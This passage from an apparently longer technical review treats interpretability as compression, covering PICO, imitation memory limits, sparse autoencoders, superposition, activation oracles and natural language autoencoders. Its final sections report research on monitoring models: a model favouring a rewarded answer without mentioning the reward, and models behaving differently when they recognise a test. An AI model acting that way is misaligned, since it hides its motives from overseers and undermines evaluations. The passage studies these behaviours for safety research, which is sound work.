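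They also trained agents to match the correct action values directly. Agents using insufficient codes played worse than those using sufficient codes, though their average error was about the same. They suspect that small errors in a few states changed the choice of action. If so, average distortion can miss the errors that affect decisions.

The forward objective's guarantee requires the code to keep everything that can be predicted. Clouds drifting slowly across the sky would stay in the code, because some reward might depend on them.

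### Learning what people need from what they do

When a person makes the decisions, the reward is usually unknown, and nobody can list which parts of an image the person uses. *Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2021) relies on the person's choices instead. Its system, PICO, counts a compressed image as good if the user does what they would have done on seeing the original. *PICO* (Reddy, 2021), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of someone steering a Mars rover from Earth over a slow connection, who needs to see obstacles but not the colour of the sky.

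The system randomly shows each user either the original image or a compressed version and records the user's action. A discriminator network then learns to predict, from the original image and the action, which version the user saw. If it can't, compression hasn't changed the user's behaviour. A second network learns to predict the discriminator's output from the compressed image, and the compressor is trained using that prediction. To make training feasible with about 1,000 examples of compressed images, the system uses an existing image-generating model that turns an image into a list of features. The compressor only chooses which features to send, and the receiver fills in the rest with plausible random values.

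They tested it on four tasks:

| Task | What the code kept | What it randomised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading handwritten digits | The digit | Handwriting style |
| Picking cars that look cheaper than $20,000 | Shape and sportiness | Paint and background |
| Checking whether eyes are covered | Glasses | Face and hair |
| Driving in a racing game | Nearby bends | Road far ahead |

In the first three, PICO needed up to two to four times fewer bits than a version that picked features at random. It also used far fewer bits than JPEG at its lowest quality setting in all three. With PICO, users' choices matched those they made on the originals more often than with JPEG for faces, about equally often for digits and less often for cars. The comparison favors PICO because the sender and receiver both need a copy of a model trained on that kind of picture, which the bit count leaves out. The researchers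 also calculated PICO's bitrates from the probabilities of the features, whereas JPEG produces actual files.

In the racing game, 12 people drove with 85 bits per frame, half of the 170 needed for all the features. They got about as far along the road as with no compression, and much further than with randomly chosen features. PICO had been trained on a different player, so the features it kept weren't specific to one person's driving.

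The clearest evidence that the code adapts comes from a second group, who saw the same car photos but judged whether each car was dark or light. This time the code kept the colour and randomised the apparent price.

PICO has two weaknesses. First, its image model can't represent some images well. An appendix to *Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making* shows a yellow sports car that came out distorted even when the compressor sent every feature. Second, the details filled in at random look real. If the compressor sent no bits, the user would see a convincing picture of some other car. Reddy and colleagues prefer this to a smeared image, but viewers can tell from a smeared image that something is missing.

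### How much an imitator has to remember

An agent that only has to copy an expert needs less information from its observations than one that has to work out the best action for itself. In the toy example, suppose the expert changes lane only when the truck is near. "Far" and "absent" can then share a code, and the rate falls from 1.58 bits to 0.92.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, prove a general version for agents that see only part of the situation and rely on memory for the rest. Let O be the current observation, and let G be the group of situations that look the same now and in which the expert would choose each action with the same probability. If the history determines G, as they assume, then G is the coarsest sufficient context, meaning that it is enough to copy the expert exactly and can be computed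 from O and any other code of the history that is also enough. The lowest possible rate for such a code is H(G|O), the uncertainty about G that remains after seeing O.

If some copying errors are acceptable, the shortest code of the whole history is still exactly as long as the shortest code of G. The argument starts by splitting the rate of any code in two:

I(C;H|O) = I(C;G|O) + I(C;H|G,O)

The last term measures the bits that describe details irrelevant to the expert's choice. We can replace the encoder with one that sees only O and G and picks each codeword with the same probability as the old encoder did for the same O and G. The expert's action depends only on O and G, so the copying errors stay the same, while the last term drops to zero. A code therefore never needs irrelevant detail to reach the best trade-off between rate and errors, although some codes that reach it may still contain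 such detail. For two equally likely actions, the flipping code in the previous section has the minimum rate at any given error frequency.

An agent that needs memory must also update its code as it goes. Li and colleagues describe a robot that sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then waits. Waiting requires neither fact, so H(G|O) is zero. But the robot needs 2 bits of memory until it grasps the object, 1 bit until it places the object, and none afterwards. If the slot lights up again just before placement, the robot doesn't need to remember the slot at all.

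Under their rule for memory, two histories may share a code if the expert acts the same way in both now and they may still share one after any continuation that is possible from both. When this relation is transitive (if A can share with B and B with C, then A can share with C), its groups give the exact minimum number of codes. When it isn't, finding the minimum takes a search that is practical only for small problems.

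Trained networks can get close to these limits. In one task, a robot arm handled objects with up to 512 different masses, but the mass never affected the expert's actions. The network's memory held 0.03 bits during grasping, compared with up to 8.71 bits in a network that also had to identify the mass. Learning is much less reliable than the theorem might suggest, however. On the grasp-and-place task with camera images and a long wait, only 1 of 16 ordinary training runs stored the information it needed. Adding a training signal that predicts the expert's future actions raised this to 13 of 16, but the robot still completed only 65% of attempts. The bit counts refer to a simplified symbolic version of each task, and the evidence from running robots is strongest up to 2 bits.

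The theorem lets the code leave out whatever the agent will see anyway. Steven Byrnes proposes something similar for hearing in *Supervised learning in the brain, part 4*, which he presents as plausible speculation. He suggests that the dorsal cochlear nucleus, which sits between the ear and the brain's main auditory areas, predicts incoming sound, such as the noise of one's own jaw, and passes on only the errors. This resembles predictive coding, a compression technique, but a decoder normally needs a copy of the predictor, and the rest of the brain has none. He answers that the brain doesn't need to reconstruct the sound, only to find the meaning that matters for behaviour. For example, hearing that tomorrow will be "hotter than expected" is informative even if one doesn't know what the speaker expected.

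But a filter of this kind removes what is predictable, whether or not it is relevant to the decision. Random static is irrelevant but unpredictable, so it would pass through.

### When the reward changes

A code built for one reward may still work for another. Zhang and colleagues prove that theirs will if the new reward depends only on things that already influenced the old one. They trained a code on a simulated walking robot, froze it, and used it to teach the robot to stand and to run. They expect the same code to fail for picking up objects, because a code trained for walking need not represent them.

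Freed and colleagues list among the limits of VIBES that its code has to be learned again for each new reward. They contrast it with DreamerV4, a larger system that learns a general-purpose code from unlabelled video but needs far more data and parameters. The forward objective also favours a general-purpose code. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no code smaller than the smallest one satisfying this objective would suffice for every task, but they leave the question open.

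Relearning also requires the original observations. If someone kept only the car photos that PICO compressed for shoppers and later wanted to survey paint colours, every photo would show a clear, realistic colour, but the image model would have made up most of the colours.

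## How short a description does a sparse autoencoder give?

PICO used people's actions as a training signal for what to keep. Researchers studying a language model's internals usually have no such signal, so they commonly fall back on a code from which a decoder can reconstruct the whole activation, and hope that people can interpret the code's parts. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for this. It replaces an activation with a much longer list of numbers, but the list is still a shorter description because nearly all of the numbers are zero.

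### From activation to dictionary and back

GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has activations of 768 numbers. Joseph Bloom's open-source SAE for its layer 8 has a dictionary of about 25,000 entries, each a direction stored as 768 numbers.

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one score per dictionary entry. A sparsifying step then sets most scores to zero. In a ReLU SAE it removes the negative scores, and in a TopK SAE it keeps only the k largest. In Bloom's SAE about 65 scores survive on average. The decoder multiplies each surviving entry's direction by its score and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of the original:

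z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

σ is the sparsifying step, z is the list of scores, and the W's and b's are learned parameters. Training adjusts them to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the squared error. The second pushes scores toward zero, and λ sets its strength. TopK SAEs don't need the second term because k already limits the number of non-zero scores. L0 denotes the average number of non-zero scores.

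This loss has no term for meaning. Researchers work out what an entry stands for afterwards, typically by looking at the texts that give it the highest scores. Sparsity is a proxy for readability that training can optimise, whereas human ratings are slow to collect and can't guide gradient training.

### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending activations to a friend who has a copy of the decoder. For each non-zero score, the sender has to specify which entry it belongs to and how large it is. The zeros cost nothing. This gives an upper bound on the description length, DL, in bits:

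DL ≤ L0·(B + log₂ D)

B is the number of bits per score and D is the number of dictionary entries. Picking one entry out of 25,000 takes log₂ 25,000 ≈ 14.6 bits. Adding 7 bits for the score gives 21.6 bits per active entry, or 1,405 bits for 65 active entries.

| Code for one GPT-2 activation | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw vector | all 768 numbers | none | 5,376 |
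| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible input | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The last row is a deliberately absurd extreme. *Interpretability as Compression* and its earlier forum version both give 13,993 bits for it, but the correct figure is 2,006. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens and the SAE's training texts are 128 tokens long, so the index takes 128 × 15.617 ≈ 1,999 bits. The formula adds 7 bits for the score, but the published figure multiplies by 7 instead. With the correction, the SAE's code is still the shortest of the three, but the extreme code becomes less than half as long as the raw vector instead of longer. Nearly all of the extreme code is the text, sent again for every activation.

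The count leaves out the dictionary, which the sender has to ship once. At 16 bits per number, 25,000 entries of 768 numbers take 307 million bits. That adds 307 bits per activation if the friend receives a million activations, and 0.3 bits if the friend receives a billion. The bound also pays for the order in which the sender lists the 65 entries, which carries no information. Without that, the SAE's code shrinks to about 1,100 bits. (The raw vector should be slightly longer than the table shows, since its numbers can be negative and need an eighth bit for the sign.)

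A bigger problem is that the codes in the table don't lose the same amount of information. The SAE explains 93% of the variance, while the others are lossless. Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that this makes the comparison slightly unfair, which understates the problem. Rate-distortion theory shows that if 7% of the variance can be lost, the best code for 768 numbers needs at most 768 × ½·log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1,473 bits per activation. It needs that many only if the numbers are independent, equally variable and normally distributed. Real activations are correlated, so the true minimum is lower. A code designed only for brevity would therefore need about as many bits as the SAE, and possibly fewer. Most of the drop from 5,376 bits comes from tolerating the 7% loss. A later section covers whether a detector would need the lost 7%. Beyond brevity, the SAE offers the chance of reading its parts.

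The same count can also measure real bandwidth. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) studies AI agents that send each other activations instead of text. One round of communication has 1,026 token positions with 512 numbers each, or about 2,052 KB. An SAE with 4,096 entries needs 12 bits per index, so with 16 active entries per position and 32-bit scores, the formula gives about 88 KB, which is 23 times smaller.

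### Explaining entries one at a time

A more complicated decoder could probably get by with fewer bits, but then the meaning of one score might depend on all the others. A dictionary of 25,000 entries has 312 million pairs, and nobody could learn how each pair interacts. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require independent additivity. The explanation of several active entries together must roughly equal the sum of their separate explanations:

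e(Σzᵢ) ≈ Σe(zᵢ)

For explanations in English, summing means putting the words together, so "blue" plus "ball" gives "blue ball". Any linear decoder meets the requirement, because each entry adds its own vector regardless of which others are active. The requirement also justifies a common experiment in which a researcher changes one entry and attributes the effect to that entry alone. It also lets a researcher count bits more exactly than the bound does, by computing the entropy of each entry's scores separately and adding them up.

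The raw activation also meets the independent additivity requirement, as Ayonrinde and colleagues note when they include it in their comparison. It is a sum of 768 fixed directions, each multiplied by one number. But people generally can't explain those 768 numbers one at a time, so independent additivity allows separate explanations without guaranteeing that they exist.

### Choosing the size of the dictionary

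Neither squared error nor the number of active entries determines how many entries the dictionary should have. Squared error keeps falling as the dictionary grows. At a fixed error, a larger dictionary usually needs fewer active entries, until every input has its own entry.

Minimum description length (MDL) is a statistical rule that picks, from the models that describe the data accurately enough, the one with the shortest total description, including the description of the model itself. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) tried a version of this on synthetic data. The researchers generated sparse vectors, randomly projected them into 32 dimensions, and learned dictionaries of various sizes. They plotted error against the total information in the code and the dictionary, and the curve "bounced" where the dictionary size matched the true number of factors. They wrote that such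 a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that networks have "real features", but asked readers to treat the note like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for the bounce in MNIST, the handwritten digits from an earlier section. They trained SAEs directly on the images rather than on a network's activations. First they fixed a tolerated squared error of 0.0150 and trained SAEs of different widths to meet it. Then they rounded the scores to about 5 bits, which barely changed the error, and compared description lengths. The results fell into three regimes:

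| Dictionary | What takes up the bits | What the entries look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow, many active entries | The scores | Small fragments of digits, or blurry overall patterns |
| Intermediate, shortest description | Scores and indices in balance | Pen strokes that several digits share |
| Very wide, few active entries | The indices | Whole digits, close to copies of training images |

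The SAE with the shortest code also had the entries that made the most sense, but the researchers judged this by eye on one small set of images. The rule also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a series of SAEs and keeping one. The best size depends on how much error is tolerated, which must be chosen separately.

### When one entry turns into several

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. They found that larger dictionaries split the entries of smaller ones, which is known as feature splitting. Sometimes this is welcome, as when an entry for mathematical terminology splits into entries for quantifiers and category theory. But they also found dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts.

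Ayonrinde and colleagues use a toy case to show when the bit count favours splitting. Suppose concepts A and B are each either present or absent. An SAE can have one entry for A and one for B, and use both when both are present. Or it can have three entries, for "A only", "B only" and "both", so that it never uses more than one. Both versions reconstruct the activation equally well. The three-entry version always has fewer active entries, so a rule that only rewards sparsity prefers it every time. Suppose each concept is present 10% of the time:

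| | Two entries | Three entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B independent: average active entries | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| A and B independent: bits | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Both present 8% of the time: average active entries | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Both present 8% of the time: bits | 0.938 | 0.685 |

When A and B are independent, the length of the two-entry code already equals their joint entropy, so a third entry can't shorten it. In this example, splitting shortens the code only once the correlation between A and B passes about 0.16. MDL therefore limits splitting but doesn't prevent it. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* adds that a real dictionary has a limited number of entries. An entry used for "both" could instead represent a new direction that reduces the error, so splitting should be harder to justify than this example suggests.

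Concepts can also form a hierarchy. Every bird is an animal, so an ordinary SAE keeps fewer entries active by having one for "bird" and another for "any other animal". Ayonrinde and colleagues propose first sending whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This always takes fewer bits, but the saving can be small. If animals appear 10% of the time and half of them are birds, the description length falls only from 0.573 bits to 0.569, while the average number of active entries rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

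### Entries with more than one dimension

Some concepts may not fit a single direction. The orientation of a curve in an image can be any angle around a circle, and an SAE can only represent this range with many entries, each covering a slice of angles. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead groups directions into blocks that activate together. In InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, one block covered all the curve orientations that earlier work had found spread over many neurons and SAE entries.

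Grouping directions into blocks saves bits on the index. Suppose a code has 8,192 blocks of three directions each, and 16 blocks are active. Identifying the active blocks takes log₂ C(8192, 16) ≈ 164 bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. An SAE with the same number of directions would have to identify 48 out of 24,576 separately, which takes about 497 bits. However, the block code has to send all three scores for each active block, even if one of them is close to zero.

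Fel and colleagues compared description lengths on DINOv3, a vision model, counting the index, the scores, the leftover error and the dictionary. They set the tolerated error by degrading the activations until performance on other tasks fell. Image classification and segmentation were essentially unaffected until about 20% of the variance was gone, but depth estimation got worse after about 10%. At the 20% level, blocks of directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four directions did best. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions still used only about three on average. Language models may differ, since depth, position and lighting are continuous and many linguistic distinctions may not be.

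### The cost of one concept per entry

An SAE entry can have its own explanation and still mix unrelated concepts. Researchers call such an entry polysemantic, and one that stands for a single concept monosemantic. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) treats polysemanticity as a third quantity alongside rate and distortion. It measures rate as the average number of active entries, not in bits, and distortion as squared error.

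They assume a known list of true concepts, each with its own direction v, and an activation that is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. For each of the SAE's m entries, they find the concept whose direction d matches best:

P = (1/m)·Σᵢ (1 − maxₗ cos²(dᵢ, vₗ))

An entry that lines up with one concept contributes 0. An equal mix of two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5, and an equal mix of ten contributes 0.9.

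Mencattini and colleagues' most general theorem is that lowering the limit on P can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion. The proof needs no assumptions about the data, because a stricter limit only leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. They say that for some data a stricter limit can leave the best rate and distortion unchanged, although they also write that monosemanticity is "never a free lunch".

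To measure the cost they need stronger assumptions. The concepts' directions must be perpendicular and of length 1, each concept is either fully present or absent, and every entry writes a plain sum of concepts with no fractional weights. Then any monosemantic SAE that never writes an absent concept obeys

D + R = E‖c‖₀

where D is the distortion, R is the rate and E‖c‖₀ is the average number of concepts present. The reason is simple. A concept that is present either gets an entry, which adds 1 to the rate, or goes missing, which adds 1 to the squared error.

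This law does not always hold for a mixed entry. Suppose salt and pepper appear together in 20% of texts, salt appears alone in 5%, rain appears alone in 20%, and the rest contain none of the three. On average, a text contains 0.65 of these concepts.

| Entries in the dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Sum | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "salt", "rain" | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0 |
| "salt and pepper", "rain" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
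| "salt", "pepper", "rain" | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |

With two entries, the mixed dictionary is better on both rate and distortion. A third entry removes the error but raises the rate from 0.40 to 0.65, because the SAE has to encode two entries every time salt and pepper appear together.

Mencattini and colleagues show that such mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, whereas earlier work attributed it to correlation between concepts. Even independent concepts often occur together if each is common. Suppose three independent concepts each appear in 90% of texts. An SAE with two entries has an error of 0.90 if it drops one concept, but only 0.18 if it merges two of them.

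They conclude that the only way to reduce polysemanticity without raising the rate or distortion is to change the training data. This holds in the toy model, but it depends on the kind of SAE they allow and on counting every active entry equally toward the rate. Counting bits, or using blocks, would change how much active entries add to the rate.

They also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, averaging about 0.6 concepts per sample. They varied k from 1 to 8, added a polysemanticity penalty of varying strength, and repeated the runs with seven random seeds. As expected, stricter limits on P worsened the best combinations of rate and distortion. The exact law assumes perpendicular directions, and six dimensions can hold at most six of them, so the experiment supports the general trade-off but can't confirm the formula.

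### Testing the tests of interpretability

Nobody has the list of true concepts for a real network, so researchers can't compute P and rely on substitutes. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine of these from SAEBench, a public collection of SAE tests, using its results for SAEs trained on Google's Gemma models. They took pairs in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both rate and distortion, and better on at least one. They reasoned that if the trade-off holds, the better SAE should be more polysemantic. A metric fails on a pair if it ranks the other SAE as more polysemantic, and random guessing would fail on half of the pairs.

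AutoInterp, which uses a language model as a judge and costs the most to run, failed on 89% of pairs for TopK SAEs and 99% for ReLU SAEs. Sparse probing, which checks how well a few entries predict a known property, had the lowest failure rate for TopK SAEs, 35%, but failed on 71% of pairs for ReLU SAEs. Only the feature-splitting metric beat random guessing on both, failing on 44% of pairs for TopK SAEs and 41% for ReLU SAEs. Mencattini and colleagues infer that no widely used metric clearly tracks polysemanticity, and suggest building tests on data whose concepts researchers control.

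They say any good metric must satisfy their criterion, but the theorem doesn't imply that. It sets a lower limit on the polysemanticity that any SAE can reach within a given budget. It doesn't rank two particular SAEs, and ordinary training doesn't aim for that minimum. One SAE may therefore beat another on rate, distortion and polysemanticity all at once, perhaps because its dictionary is larger. A perfect measure of P would then fail the criterion. So AutoInterp's 89% could mean that the judge is unreliable, or that the more efficient SAEs really were easier to interpret.

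### Superposition as lossy compression

SAEs need more entries than an activation has numbers because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but five features can share it if their directions are 72 degrees apart. Reading one feature then picks up 31% of the strength of each immediate neighbour, since cos 72° ≈ 0.31. If features are rarely present at the same time, there is usually no such interference, and a ReLU with a suitable bias can remove it when it is small.

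Superposition is a property of a layer, while polysemanticity is a property of one neuron or one dictionary entry. A layer in superposition must have polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, for instance when the feature directions don't line up with the neurons.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, work out how far such packing could go. If a feature is zero a fraction S of the time and otherwise carries H bits, the best code needs

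R = (1 − S) + h₂(S)/H

dimensions per feature. As in the SAE bound, one part pays for the values and the other for saying which features are active. For features that are zero 99% of the time and carry 16 bits, R is 0.015, so one dimension could serve about 66 features. Small trained networks came close to this curve, with some deviations where they settled on sturdier but less efficient arrangements. Marshall and Kirchner also show that for some tasks, decoding an optimal code is almost always computationally hard. They suspect that a network with a nearly optimal code would be very difficult to interpret.

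Measuring superposition in a real network is harder, because the number of features is unknown. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate it from an SAE. They add up the size of each entry's scores over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives each entry a share pᵢ. The measure is then

F = e^H(p), ψ = F/N

where H(p) is the entropy of the shares in natural-log units and N is the number of neurons. F is the number of "effective features". Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give F = 2.6, because the minor entries count for less. In a layer of two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the equal case and 1.3 in the unequal one. Bereska and colleagues interpret ψ = 1 as the limit of lossless coding and anything above it as lossy compression, in which features interfere.

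That interpretation is less rigorous than the formula. Shannon's theorem, which Bereska and colleagues cite for it, is about sending one symbol at a time, where pᵢ is the probability of symbol i. But several features can be active at once, and a feature's share of total activation isn't its probability of being sent. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks rather than to count features.

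The measure works well for comparing networks in the cases where they could check it. They trained 100 toy networks to compress 20 features into five neurons, then computed the measure from an SAE's output alone. It correlated at 0.94 with the value they calculated from the networks' own weights. The measure also depends on the SAE's settings. As they enlarged the dictionary, F levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if it was weak because the SAE went on splitting features.

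Their results with the measure are exploratory and mostly come from small networks:

- Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, cut effective features by up to half. They suggest that the network stores each feature in several neurons as insurance, which leaves room for fewer features.
- Networks that reverse or sort short sequences never went above ψ = 1. When the researchers squeezed them below about 12 dimensions for reversal or 10 for sorting, performance deteriorated and then collapsed. Features in these tasks are active most of the time, so they can't share dimensions safely.
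- A network learning addition modulo 53 first memorised examples and later generalised suddenly. F dropped sharply at that moment.
- In Pythia-70M, a small language model, F was highest in an early feed-forward layer. The paper gives both 5,600 and 10,000 effective features for it, or roughly 11 to 20 per neuron.

Bereska and colleagues found that training a network to resist adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that fool the network, can either increase or reduce superposition. An earlier hypothesis held that interference between features makes these attacks possible, which implies that such training should reduce superposition. In image classifiers with two classes, the number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original value, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. The researchers' explanation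 is that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while crowded ones prune features. They have no explanation for several cases in which mild adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training then pushed it below where it started.

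## Can an activation be compressed into readable text?

An SAE's code is a list of dictionary entries that someone has to label. Researchers have also tried skipping the dictionary and training a language model to describe an activation in plain English. A person can read the description directly, and English can express much more than a fixed list of entries. But nobody has correct descriptions of activations to train on.

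### Training a model to answer questions about activations

One way around this is to use activations for which the surrounding text already supplies the answer. *LatentQA* describes a decoder, a language model fine-tuned to take in another model's activations and answer open-ended questions about them. The decoder is trained on conversations in which an earlier instruction establishes some property. If the user has asked for paradoxes about quantum mechanics, for example, the decoder learns to answer questions about what the assistant is doing from activations later in the conversation. It beat probes at tasks such as recovering a hidden system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user arrives.

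Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* trained decoders of this kind on a broader mixture of tasks, including one that needs no labels. In that task, the decoder receives an activation from somewhere in a document and predicts the text just before or after it. According to the conference version, the decoders could recover facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that did not appear in the input, even though the decoders had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

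About 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples asked the oracle to predict nearby text. As a side effect, an oracle that can reconstruct the surrounding words can answer many questions from those words alone. Jakkli and colleagues (2026) call this text inversion in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. Suppose a model is working through modular arithmetic and then writes "Wait". If the oracle answers that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may have detected the uncertainty or only recovered the phrase "modular arithmetic".

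They tested for this with 25 pairs of word problems. One version of each problem was complete and the other left out a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They collected 54 phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that gave no hint of which version the model had seen. Each phrase was worded identically for both versions, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases.

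In another test, the model answered arithmetic problems without writing out any steps, and the oracle had to predict the answer. It kept returning 10 and 12, even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369. When Jakkli and colleagues asked open questions about a model's reasoning, a judge rated 49.4% of 77 answers as vague or generic.

The oracles did detect a change in one case where the text gave little sign of it. The researchers pushed the model's activations in a "pirate" direction, too weakly to change its writing noticeably, and a language model that read only the text found nothing odd.

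An oracle is also a capable language model, so its answers may come from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the published version of this work, treats this problem separately from text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about topics that Chinese models censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and it revealed the censored information more readily when they gave it no activations.

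### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder scores a description of an activation by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it, so it needs no questions or known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details behind Anthropic's announcement. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

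The verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, and the activation replaces one word's vector in that prompt. The verbaliser generates four or five short passages of text. It never receives the document that produced the activation.

The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. The score is the squared distance between the two vectors. Since the method first scales every activation to length 1, the text doesn't have to record its original length.

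If both copies start with their ordinary weights, the verbaliser generates nonsense, because it was not trained on inputs with an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut off pieces of text at random points, save the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. One piece, about Korean politics in 1519, stops in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's summary mentions the unfinished title and the formal style of a historical chronicle. They then train the verbaliser to generate the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

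Claude wrote these summaries without seeing any activations. They are guesses about what a model might represent, based on the text.

After the warm start, reinforcement learning improves the reconstruction. The verbaliser generates several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring descriptions more likely. The verbaliser can't learn by ordinary gradient descent because choosing a word is a discrete step. The reconstructor is trained by gradient descent, with a regression step on the same batch. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

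The reconstruction score doesn't reward readable English, or even true statements. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while FVE went up. The warm start prevents this at the beginning, and a penalty discourages it later. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how the penalty works. At each word, it compares the verbaliser's current probabilities with the ones it had just after the warm start, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D from an earlier section. The reward is then roughly

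reward = −(reconstruction error) − λ·D

where λ sets how strongly the penalty ties the verbaliser to its original way of writing. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, an independent reproduction on a Gemma 4 model, uses λ = 0.01.

### How many bits the text can hold

None of these papers gives the rate of an NLA in bits, but a rough calculation bounds it for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the open models for which Anthropic released an NLA. Training limits each description to 150 tokens, and the model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens. Choosing one takes at most log₂ 152,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, so a description can hold at most

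150 × 17.2 ≈ 2,580 bits

An activation of this model has 3,584 numbers, or 57,344 bits at 16 bits each, so the text is at least 22 times smaller. Anthropic's own NLAs allow just under 500 tokens, which would raise the limit on the text's size to about 8,600 bits if Claude's vocabulary is a similar size.

The actual rate must be far lower, because nearly all sequences of 150 tokens are gibberish. A good language model can typically encode ordinary prose in around 3 bits per token, or about 450 bits for 150 tokens. Some of those bits record only the choice between equivalent wordings, which the verbaliser makes at random, so they carry no information about the activation.

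*nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, the page for the released verbaliser, lists an FVE of 0.752. If the activation's 3,584 numbers were independent, equally variable and normally distributed, the rate-distortion formula from the previous section would require about 3,600 bits for that FVE, which is more than the text can hold even under the loose limit. Most of the variance must therefore lie in a much smaller number of directions. The next section covers whether the variance that survives is the part that matters.

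### Editing the text to change the model

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should let a researcher change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet from the first section, where Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to have planned the rhyme "rabbit". In the description of the activation at the line break, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's real activation.

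A strong enough intervention stopped the model from rhyming with "rabbit" and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, but it succeeded only about half the time. Some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Completely replacing the activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

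Steering toward "mouse" might make a model write about mice whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. However, the original behaviour is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

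Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading of this result. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may simply respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalised. The experiment would then show that this part of the activation affects the answer, but not that it encodes a belief. Another gap is that the reconstructor produces the steering vector. If it has learned what "penalty" means in activation space, the vector would be useful even if the verbaliser's original description was mostly wrong.

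A case from the testing of Opus 4.6 is more convincing, because researchers could check the conclusion without the NLA. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and in one message even before the word "vodka" appeared. So the researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

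### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so safety researchers want to know when this happens even if the output doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description for each token, and had a grader look for signs that the model regarded the situation as a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description showed such signs.

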